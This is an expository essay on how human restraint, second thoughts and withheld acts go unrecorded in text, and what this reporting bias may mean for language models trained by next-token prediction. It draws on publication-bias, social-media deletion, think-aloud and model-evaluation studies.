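# Unwritten human deliberation and what models trained on human data learn about restraint

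## Imitation learning and the kinds of deliberation that go unwritten

Unwritten deliberation is the reasoning, doubt or weighing of options that shaped what a person did but left no text behind. For example, someone gets an irritating email from a colleague, types a furious reply, rereads it, thinks about Monday's meeting and closes the window without sending. The mail server has a record of the colleague's message but no reply, just as it would if the recipient had been on holiday.

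Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote and kept. If that text tends to leave out second thoughts and decisions to hold back, a model that learns by copying it could end up with a lopsided picture of human conduct, with many sent emails and few unsent ones. Whether the text is lopsided and whether that makes models less careful are separate questions.

### Next-word prediction as imitation

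A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the aim as getting the model "to output human-like text" and divides the work into encoding documents as tokens and learning to predict each token from all those before it. The textbook traces the idea to Andrey Markov, who modelled language as a chain of dependent symbols, and to Claude Shannon, who used a look-up table of how often each character followed the few before it.

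In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_H$, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid a_1, \dots, a_{h-1})$$

Here $\pi(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigned to the token the writer used. Suppose a message begins "I am so" and continues "sorry". If the model assigned "sorry" a probability of 0.2, that position scores log 0.2, about −1.6. With a probability of 0.9, the score would be about −0.1.

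Training a language model to predict human text is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner gets recordings of a demonstrator and tries to behave the same way. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, predicts the demonstrator's action from whatever the learner can observe. A self-driving car, for example, learns to predict a human driver's steering from the view of the road. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only effect of acting is to add that token to the end. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text.

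The sum above has one term for each token in the document. A sentence that the writer deleted has no term, and neither does a ten-minute pause. Rohatgi and colleagues also restate a known guarantee: if the family of models is rich enough to contain the process that produced the data, then with enough documents the model's output comes to match the data, however long the documents are, and on any measure of quality it does about as well as the data did. That is a reassuring theorem, but the demonstrator in it is whatever process put text into the collection, and that process includes people deciding what to publish. A perfect imitator of sent emails writes the sort of emails that people send. (A demonstrator may also act on something the learner cannot observe, a hidden cause, which brings troubles of its own.)

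Text records inaction less well than a driving log does. The log has an entry at every fixed interval, so a driver who does nothing still leaves a null action. Text isn't recorded at fixed intervals, so someone who decides not to write leaves no entry. A model can learn to predict where a discussion thread ends, but a thread that ended because someone thought better of replying looks the same as one that everyone forgot.

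### What the later stages add

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, which makes its Olmo 3 models a convenient example, though not necessarily a typical one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled web pages, academic PDFs and other sources. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. A further stage trains the model to handle long documents.

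*OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term "mid-training" may have first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. The Olmo mid-training mix includes reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The Olmo team had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write some of these traces to exercise particular mental skills, including self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking. So some of the reconsidering in a current training set was written by models rather than people.

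The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good responses. The data change but the objective stays mostly the same, since, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) points out, next-token prediction underlies both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls its fine-tuning step behavioural cloning, with another language model as the demonstrator.

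After that, training moves away from copying examples. In preference tuning, developers train the model to favour the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, something scores them (a program that checks a mathematical answer, say), and training strengthens whatever scored well, even if nobody has demonstrated it. The Olmo team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on examples, to study how the earlier data affect the result. This approach is called zero-RL.

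A finished chatbot is therefore an imitation learner that has since been modified. Scott Alexander goes further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), arguing that even prediction is only the task a model was trained on and does not settle what the model is. He says that people predict sense data at the same level that models predict tokens, and that nobody thinks this fully describes a person.

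### Restraint, second thoughts and abstention

Restraint means deliberately not acting, speaking or answering when one could have. A man with no phone signal is not holding back from texting his ex, because he can't text her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* describes an account of refraining, associated with G. H. von Wright, as not doing something one is able to do. In *Negative Agency*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke adds further conditions: the person believes she can act, she intends not to, this intention causes her not to act while leaving her in control, and she is aware that she isn't acting. Without the intention and the awareness, she may only have omitted the act unwittingly, like someone who forgets to buy milk on the way home.

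One of Clarke's examples is refraining from typing a sentence. He argues that in many such cases no action, and perhaps no event at all, can be identified as the refraining. Some refraining does involve action. A mime works hard to hold a pose, and someone who shoves her hands in her pockets to keep them off the chocolates does something a camera would catch. But quite often nothing happens, which makes restraint hard to find in a record.

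Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. *There Is No Free Won't* (2013) divides decisions about action into what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all, the last of which includes cancelling a prepared movement at the final moment. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, remark that this "whether" part is hard to examine because it "does not result in any overt behavior". They used a game in which a marble starts to roll down a ramp. If the marble turns green, the player must press a button quickly to stop it from crashing; if it stays white, the player may press or let it roll. Frequent green marbles create an urge to press, so letting a white one roll takes some restraint. A missing press counts as data only because the experimenters know, for each marble, that the player had the chance to press, and nobody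 keeps a record of such chances for ordinary writing.

A second thought is a reconsideration that changes or checks an earlier step or intention. It doesn't have to end in restraint. The person who wrote the furious email might have sent a milder version, or the same one after checking the facts. Restraint can also happen without a second thought, since some people have a standing rule against answering when angry. Slow changes of mind, over months of study or experience, are different from second thoughts. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that models that learn by imitation can copy a person as they are today but not the process by which long-term learning changes that person.

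The usual term for restraint in models is abstention, which means declining, asking or stopping when an answer or action would be wrong, harmful or unjustified. Some definitions are broader than others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the term for questions that a model cannot reliably resolve. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, include flat "I don't know" answers, expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. They argue that a system should abstain fully if the question has no possible answer, if the model has no confidence in its response, or if responding would go against human values. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, extend the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent abstains when it refuses, asks for clarification or withholds a critical action, but it has to say so, and halting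 silently partway through does not count.

A chatbot has to reply with something, so it abstains in writing, whereas a person can close the email window without writing anything. The nearest human counterpart to a model's refusal is a written one, such as a forum reply that reads "no idea, ask a doctor". The data doesn't include the people who saw the same question, knew they could not answer it and moved on.

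### Where deliberation drops out

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process whose steps are usually absent from pretraining data. Its example is a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". To write it, Hinton had to know how GPT-4 came about, see a likeness to a caterpillar storing up nutrients, and judge the comparison apt. A reader has to supply all of that, along with any comparisons Hinton tried and dropped. People also do a lot of their reconsidering out loud, and *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, on Schneier on Security, argues that models learn mainly from written language and may miss the free-wheeling character of live speech.

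People write down other deliberation and then withhold or delete it, as when someone drafts a furious email but doesn't send it, or a novelist cuts a paragraph. In 2013 Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer published "Self-Censorship on Facebook", a study of posts that people began but never posted. Rob Horning, in *Endless feedback*, objects to the word "censorship", since not posting may be a matter of privacy, reticence or good sense. The objection is fair and could go further, since someone might also abandon a draft because they were interrupted. Still, unlike silent thought, withheld writing existed as text for a while, and software could in principle have kept it.

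People publish some deliberation, but it remains scarce or developers remove it. Someone might write a long post about nearly quitting a job and deciding to stay, but whether such posts are as common as the decisions behind them depends on what people find worth writing up. A mismatch between how often things happen and how often people report them is called reporting bias. Developers then filter and rewrite what people publish. For the ordinary web pages in the mid-training mix, Ettinger and colleagues kept only documents from the top tenth by estimated quality. They also took Reddit posts and comments from academically relevant forums and had a language model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions. That conversion could easily drop a comment such as "actually, having reread your post, I'd take that back." These steps may not reduce deliberation overall, though. A quality filter might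 well favour careful, qualified prose over snap judgements, and the same mix also contains many reasoning traces.

### Rare in the text, absent in the model

Is deliberation rare in text, compared with how often it occurs in life? If it is, does the rarity make a model less cautious?

The first of these questions is about people and their records. Counting the hedges or retractions in a collection of text cannot answer it alone, because the count has to be divided by an estimate of how many there were to record to estimate the recording rate, the share that gets recorded. Even rare passages can add up to a lot of text at this scale. If one in a million tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data came from passages in which someone thinks better of something, that would still be nearly six million tokens.

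Knowing that writers seldom state their deliberation does not settle whether a model learns caution from their text, because the model may infer what they leave out. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imagined transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. The transcript omits the silence, but the answer depends on what the professor thought during it, so a model that predicts the answer well has to infer something about that thinking. By the same reasoning, a model could learn a good deal about second thoughts from the texts that came after them, such as an oddly measured reply to a rude message or a contract clause that only makes sense if somebody once had a bad experience.

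How well a real model can infer unwritten deliberation is an empirical question. The training objective rewards any inference that improves prediction, but a model has limited capacity and may never learn a difficult inference that improves only a few predictions. Unsent messages are hard even in principle, because there is often no later text that the hidden thought would explain.

Conversely, a model can fail to act on something that is plentiful in its training text. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives the example of ChatGPT, which may well predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but will often choose another punchline because later training discouraged swearing. Such training could suppress caution just as easily if a developer rewarded finished tasks and gave no credit for stopping to ask. Even without later training, a pretrained model reproduces habits in contexts like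 those where they appeared in its training text, so it might have been trained on many warnings in medical leaflets and still write none into a shell script.

A model's behaviour is weak evidence of how much caution its training text contained. If the model is cautious, for example, its developers may have written the refusals themselves. To establish a connection, researchers have to vary the data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Wen and colleagues' survey found no existing research on abstention at the pretraining stage, and listed the effect of refusals in pretraining text as a topic to investigate. Two years later, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* still described the effect of individual training examples on abstention as underexplored, even in fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller and easier to alter.

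## How second thoughts and withheld acts drop out before anything is published

How lopsided a record becomes depends on how often acts and withheld acts are each recorded. A short calculation relates these two rates to what a reader of the record would see.

### Two recording rates

Take a large number of decisions in which somebody could either act or refrain. Let $p$ be the share in which they refrain, $r_R$ the recording rate for refrainings and $r_A$ the recording rate for acts. The record then contains refrainings in proportion to $p \times r_R$ and acts in proportion to $(1-p) \times r_A$. If $q$ is the share of records that are refrainings, dividing one quantity by the other gives

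$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_R}{r_A}$$

The fractions on either side of the equals sign are odds (a share divided by the remainder), so a share of 40% has odds of 40 to 60. The odds of restraint in text equal its odds in life times the ratio of the two recording rates.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 decisions are to act and 40 are to refrain. Half of the decisions to act leave a record (30), as does one in twenty of the decisions to refrain (2). Decisions to refrain are therefore 2 of the 32 records, or about 6%, although they were 40% of all decisions. The formula gives the same result, since 40/60 times 0.05/0.5 is 1/15, or odds of 2 to 30.

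Only the ratio of the rates matters. If people had recorded just 5% of their acts too, the record would hold 3 acts and 2 refrainings, and refrainings would still make up 40% of it. So leaving most of life unwritten doesn't by itself distort the proportion. The ratio can also be more extreme than the example suggests, because people may describe one event many times. Forty wedding guests might describe a punch they saw, whereas at most one person can report deciding not to throw one. The formula still works if each $r$ stands for the average number of records per event.

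Two cases of restraint in 32 records would also be the expected result if people refrained in about 6% of their decisions and recorded all decisions at the same rate. Determining whether restraint was rare or recorded less often than action requires separate information about the unrecorded cases.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Social scientists have one such source in Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review and archives the experiments. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what happened to the experiments run between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers online and emailed the researchers behind more than a hundred experiments for which they had found none. They dropped 28 experiments, mostly because they couldn't establish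 the results or what had happened to them, which left 221.

A result counted as strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if it left all or most of them unsupported, and mixed otherwise. The researchers never wrote up 4.4% of the strong results, 12.2% of the mixed ones and 64.6% of the null ones.

| Result | Experiments run | Written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
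| Strong | 91 | 87 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 72 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 17 | 10 |
| Total | 221 | 176 | 106 |

Real experiments illustrate the formula. The odds of a null result among the experiments run were 48 to 173, or 0.28. Researchers wrote up 35% of the null results and 92% of the others, a ratio of about 0.39. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.107, or 17 to 159, as the odds of a null result among the write-ups. Null results therefore fell from 22% of the experiments to a little under 10% of the write-ups.

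To be published, a study must be written up and then accepted, and the rates for the two steps multiply. Nearly all of the distortion came from which results were written up. Among written papers, 10 of 17 with null results and 56 of 87 with strong results were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between the strength of a written-up result and its publication. A review of journal rejections alone would therefore have missed the problem.

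Researchers could have written each of these papers and didn't, although a null result is not itself an act of restraint. Franco and colleagues obtained detailed explanations by email for 26 of the unwritten papers. Fifteen researchers thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had lowered the project's priority and turned to other work. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller, less representative samples. Without the emails, readers of those two papers could not have known that an earlier study had produced a null result.

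The classification of results as strong or null relies on the researchers' own descriptions, but Franco and colleagues report that even implausibly high rates of misclassification would not overturn the pattern. They also think these experiments probably understate the bias elsewhere, because researchers who had won a competitive grant had more reason than most to publish.

A follow-up study, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined projects that began after the original study's period, when the open science movement was urging researchers to report everything. Researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but the tendency was much weaker than in the previous decade.

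### Posts that people typed and did not share

Most withheld writing is never recorded, but Facebook could observe its users typing. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Das and Kramer studied 3.9 million English-speaking users in the US and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. Code in the user's browser recorded when someone had entered at least five characters into the box for a post or comment. If the user shared nothing from that box within ten minutes, the study counted the text as withheld.

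Over the 17 days, 71% of users withheld something at least once. Users held back 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments. The rate was 38% for posts to groups, 34% for status updates and 25% for posts on a friend's timeline. Das and Kramer suggest that people hesitate when they can't tell who will read a post, or when the space has a narrow topic that the post might not fit.

The ten-minute rule counts some things as self-censorship that aren't restraint. It includes a user who typed "happy b" and then had to get off the bus, and one who took eleven minutes over a long post and then shared it. Das and Kramer defend counting the second case as temporary self-censorship, but they say the rates were higher than they had expected and are probably inflated by false positives. The rule also misses a lot of restraint. Someone who typed an insult, deleted it and posted something civil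 four minutes later counts as having shared, so the rule doesn't record second thoughts that led to milder wording. It also misses users who considered posting but never typed anything.

A bigger gap in the data is why people abandoned their posts. To protect privacy, the code reported only that a user had entered text and never sent the text itself to Facebook's servers. Nobody can now tell which posts were withheld out of tact, which were dropped as dull, and which were interrupted. Das and Kramer take possible reasons from an earlier diary study, in which 18 Facebook users noted things they had thought about posting but didn't. Some wanted to avoid arguing with, offending or boring people. Others felt that the post didn't fit the image they wanted to present. Some gave up because the technology was inconvenient, for instance on a phone app, which isn't really restraint. A sample of 18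 is too small to show how common each reason was among the 3.9 million users Das and Kramer studied.

People may also hold back more in writing than in conversation. Tech Policy Press' *The Futility Factor* describes a survey about political opinions in which 55.3% of respondents avoided sharing any on Facebook, against 18% offline. Offline, the most common response was to share part of what they thought. If this pattern is general, written records come disproportionately from settings where people say least, while conversations in which people hedge, change the subject or share only some of their views mostly leave no text.

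### Deletions and keystrokes

Some people have their second thoughts after posting. In *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022) followed more than 200,000 Twitter users for four weeks in August 2015 and found that about 11% of tweets disappear. Deleted tweets were more likely than others to look regrettable to annotators, but most did not. The annotators agreed that 16 of 100 deleted tweets looked regrettable, compared with 6 of 100 that had stayed up, a statistically significant difference. An earlier study discussed in the paper found that people mostly deleted tweets because of typos or to rephrase them.

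Survey answers also suggest that much deletion is routine cleanup. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) surveyed 191 people in Europe and the US, 82% of whom had deleted at least one post. Participants reported that 24% of deletions came within two minutes of posting and about 35% came after more than a week. Their main reason for deleting a post was that it had become irrelevant with time. Yet 51% of the same participants felt that a deleted post was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner.

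Whether a deleted post ends up in a text collection depends on when the page was copied. If a program copies the page an hour after someone posts, and the writer deletes the post the following week, the collection keeps the post but has no record of the deletion. A program that first copies the page a month later captures neither. The second thought is collected only if the writer publishes it, as in "I've taken down my earlier post, I had the dates wrong."

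Writers also change their minds within a draft, and software can record these changes. The essay-writing tool in *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) saves the draft whenever the writer presses backspace, which preserves the discarded wording. *ScholaWrite* (2025) collected months of keystrokes from scholars writing papers that were later published. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed 869 logs of people editing the abstracts of scientific papers. The logs contain 236,033 edits, about 270 per session, and the finished abstracts show none of them. The participants were revising text supplied by the experimenters, some of it AI-generated, so people may edit their own prose at a different rate.

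Researchers still have to interpret a log of edits. *IRIS* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring a document's history, applies rules from earlier research. It counts a long pause before a burst of typing as planning, fast typing with few pauses as turning thoughts into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. These rules are reasonable, but a writer may also pause for a long time because someone interrupted her. And if she replaces "proves" with "suggests", the keystrokes don't show whether she doubted the evidence or expected a hostile reviewer.

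### Asking people to think aloud

Researchers have to ask people about thoughts they never typed. In a think-aloud study, the experimenter gives someone a task, tells them to say whatever comes to mind as they work, and then studies the transcript.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the classic case for having people think aloud as they work on a problem. They argued that people can report what they are attending to at that moment because it is in short-term memory. Putting it into words may slow them down but shouldn't change the course of their thinking, unless they are asked to explain or justify it. Giving reasons can change their thinking because they may need to work out an explanation that solving the problem didn't require.

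In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued against trusting such explanations. They claimed that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, and that when asked why they did something, they offer a plausible theory. In one study, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered.

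The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The passers-by were explaining a choice afterwards, which Ericsson and Simon did not think people could reliably do. A passer-by thinking aloud while choosing might have truthfully said that the last pair felt softer, but the researcher would still have learned nothing about the effect of position. A spoken report can therefore be good evidence of what someone was thinking but poor evidence of what caused the decision. The same is true of restraint. A man who closes an angry email unsent may correctly report that he was thinking about Monday's meeting, even if he stopped because he was tired.

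People may also have no words to report. In experience sampling, participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments and note what was in their mind just before the beep. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt did this with 30 students in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008) and interviewed them about each moment. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the samples and mental images in about a third. In roughly a fifth, the students described a definite thought without words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. The proportions varied widely between students. The study was small and relied on self-report, and a random beep will rarely catch someone deciding to hold back. Still, if the results are roughly right, people in think-aloud studies are putting much of what they say into words for the first time.

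### What 640 people said while doing sums

Think-aloud studies used to involve a handful of participants, because coding the transcripts took so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and another 60 play without instructions to talk. Players add, subtract, multiply or divide four given numbers to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24). Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

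A speech-recognition system transcribed the recordings, and a language model then turned each transcript into a map of the moves the player had considered. The model agreed with the two human coders less well than they agreed with each other, but it coded all the transcripts in under two hours for $74, while the humans would have needed about 816 hours. The submitted equation shows only the route that worked, but the maps also include many of the player's false starts. Players who failed had usually tried more operations than those who succeeded.

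The participants were paid volunteers who had been told to talk through arithmetic problems and had nothing to be embarrassed about, but they still left a fair amount unsaid. Software checked every 20 seconds whether they were speaking and prompted them if they had gone quiet. Even so, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task. Further exclusions left 4,947 attempts from 541 people. The remaining transcripts have gaps too. On problems that could be solved only by division, 47% of the people who failed show no sign of dividing in their transcripts, but some of them may have tried it silently.

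People who thought aloud while playing solved 49% of their problems, against 53% for the silent group on the same problems, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. They were also slower, taking 125 seconds on average rather than 118. However, the same problems were hard for both groups, and Wurgaft and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. This is good support for Ericsson and Simon on puzzles, but it is less reassuring about a person deciding whether to insult their boss, who might well decide differently while being recorded.

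Speech adds information that a record of choices lacks. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) reports on an automated search for mathematical models of how people make decisions. When the search used transcripts of people thinking aloud as well as their choices, it produced models that predicted behaviour better and had a different structure than it did from choices alone. This suggests that a record of what people chose may not be enough for an imitation learner to identify how they chose it.

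### People and models on the same problems

Language models also produce a running commentary when they write reasoning traces. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. Ten of these were well-defined story problems. The others asked for a diagnosis or an analysis of a messier situation, such as a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

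After that adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. These included backtracking, the element closest to a second thought, which averaged 0.30 for models and 0.22 for people. The comparison sets everything a model wrote in its trace against only what a person said. Li and colleagues, citing Ericsson and Simon, point out that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, so the human transcripts probably understate the human thinking. People may have scored lower because less of their reconsidering was recorded, rather than because they reconsidered less.

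That explanation doesn't work for the two elements that were more common in people: context awareness, which means taking account of one's circumstances and the other people involved, and self-awareness, which includes judging one's own knowledge and abilities. In the problem about the friend, one participant talked about why slow replies hurt and admitted that the feeling might not be logical. The model's trace, more than twice as long, analysed the situation from outside. If people leave things out when they speak, these two differences may be larger than they appear in the transcripts.

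People and models also differed in their failed attempts. People's backtracking score barely changed, at 0.20 in correct attempts and 0.23 in incorrect ones, while the models' score fell from 0.34 to 0.13. The models also checked individual steps much less when they failed. People spent more of their failed attempts monitoring themselves, and some said they were no good at this sort of problem. Judging by the averages, only about a fifth of the 450 model traces ended in a wrong answer, so the figures for model failures rest on fewer than a hundred traces. The drop still matters for caution, because a spoken doubt gives a listener some warning of a mistake, and the models' failed traces gave less warning.

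Recordings of people thinking aloud are scarce, so a developer might have a model write more of them. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested this approach using transcripts from learners working with a tutoring program. A model was given what the learner had just said, sometimes with the problem and the tutor's feedback, and wrote the learner's next remark. The paper's subtitle describes the results as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident", which makes them a poor substitute for recordings of people having second thoughts.

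## What counts of text corpora show

Well before chatbots, programmers tried to give computers common sense by having them collect general claims from text, such as that a person may have eyes. They usually considered a claim more reliable if it appeared more often. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) compared phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text with what everyone knows about daily life. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. The text described people as late fifteen times as often as on time, and mentioned them inhaling nearly six times as often as exhaling.

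Gordon and Van Durme trace part of this reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. If you tell a friend that you paid for a book, you don't add that you owned it afterward. People also write about what they find interesting or important, whether or not it is rare. Scratches on the left bicep may be less common than pregnancies, but hardly anybody writes about the scratches.

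Software that takes its sources at face value can reach badly wrong conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme mention that Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database contained only famous people from that period.

To measure the bias, researchers need to know how often things really happen. Governments collect such figures for traffic accidents, and Gordon and Van Durme compared them with the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

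| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. In the recording-rate formula, this ratio is the factor by which text inflates the odds that a crash involved a plane rather than a car. The figure is rough because the web text also covers crashes in other years and countries, fictional crashes, and retellings of the same disaster. Even if it were a hundred times too high, text would still inflate the odds by a factor of 180.

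### Why people seldom write about what didn't happen

No writer could list everything that doesn't happen at a given moment. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) discusses this in connection with image captions. Someone describing a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots. The remark would give more information than anyone needs and suggest that parrots mattered. Negative sentences also take people longer to process than positive ones.

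Kamath and colleagues searched for negation in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, and checked samples by hand. About 0.8% of the captions contained one of their search terms, but they estimate that only 0.1% used negation to describe the image. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

Writers do mention that something didn't happen when readers would otherwise have expected it. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", which makes sense only because people who crash cars often get hurt. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such sentences as a source of common sense, since the writer's surprise shows what normally happens.

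The same principle applies to restraint. "He didn't hit the man" implies that he might have. Someone who waits in a queue for ten minutes without shoving anybody has nothing to report, and usually hasn't restrained himself, because shoving never crossed his mind. People who do hold back have considered the act, but their readers may not have known it was likely. A woman who nearly told her sister what she thought of the wedding plans would have to explain a lot of family history before readers saw why her silence was worth reporting.

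Restraint that gets written about is likely to be dramatic. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and people still write about it. A technician who sees an odd reading, suspects the sensor and decides not to shut down the machine is much less likely to get an article. Text could therefore give a reader a fair idea of how people behave when everything depends on their holding back, but a poor idea of how often they hold back in ordinary situations.

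How often people mention non-events also depends on what someone asks them. Kamath and colleagues had paid participants caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Only 2 of the 100 captions contained negation under the instructions used for a well-known caption collection, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for it. Requiring longer captions, without saying what to include, mostly produced more of what people would have mentioned anyway. So people can describe what is absent, but they leave it out unless they think somebody wants to know.

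### Whether models correct for the bias

A model trained on skewed text does not necessarily reproduce the skew. The most thorough tests of whether models do so have used colour. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in a huge collection of books, presumably because people take the yellow for granted. They asked crowdworkers how often 521 familiar objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared their answers with language models' answers. The models' answers were closer to the skewed text than to people's judgements.

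Those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger ones in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often accompanied the object in books was right 43.9% of the time. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored over 80% when the prompt included five worked examples. As the models grew, their answers came to match human judgements more closely than they matched the text counts.

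Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have made better use of longer passages that state an object's colour, or learned that "most bananas" calls for a different answer from "the banana". Either way, a model can still recover a fact from text when people seldom state it.

Evidence about events is more mixed. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early models on how often people do various things. The models gave some probability to actions that the phrase counts had missed, but their estimates were less accurate overall than the counts, mostly because they exaggerated how often rare events happen. One model continued a story about a man turning on a tap with "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

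Later models learned more about what is normal, though not equally well in every area. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested which of two sentences models assigned the higher probability. The models almost always rated a teacher buying a laptop as more probable than a laptop buying a teacher. They less consistently rated a nanny tutoring a boy as more probable than the reverse. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) got better results with physical events, such as chilling a drink using ice rather than snow, and concluded that modern models can overcome reporting bias to some extent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the earlier pairs were harder because they depended on social knowledge and the likelihood of such events varies more with context.

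That difference matters here because whether someone would hold back is usually a social question. A model might learn from text that bananas are yellow without learning how often people let an insult pass. Bananas have one typical colour, which many indirect remarks can confirm, but the right response to an insult depends on who said it and what happened recently.

Models can also be misled by words that are related, such as "brake" and "car". Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 pretrained models on pairs of sentences like one in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is unlikely but possible, and one in which a brake does, which is impossible. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. However, a model may contain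 knowledge that these probabilities don't reveal. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examined models' internal activity and found patterns that separated possible, impossible and nonsensical events more reliably than earlier tests had suggested.

Models that learn from captions have been particularly weak at handling negation. Kamath and colleagues gave them a picture of an object and four captions, each saying what the object was not, such as "not red". Only one caption was true. CLIP models trained on LAION to match images with captions chose it between 11% and 14% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They tended to ignore "not" and so favoured captions naming a quality the object did have. Larger models and more data barely helped.

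An estimated 0.1% of LAION-2B is still about two million captions, so the CLIP models had plenty of examples of negation. But rarity may not be the whole explanation. Some researchers blame the training task, because a model can usually match a caption to its picture without using the information in "not". Models that write text did better on the whole. OpenAI's o1 scored 64.7%, although GPT-4o scored only 22.2%. Both date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

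### Backtracking in mathematical documents

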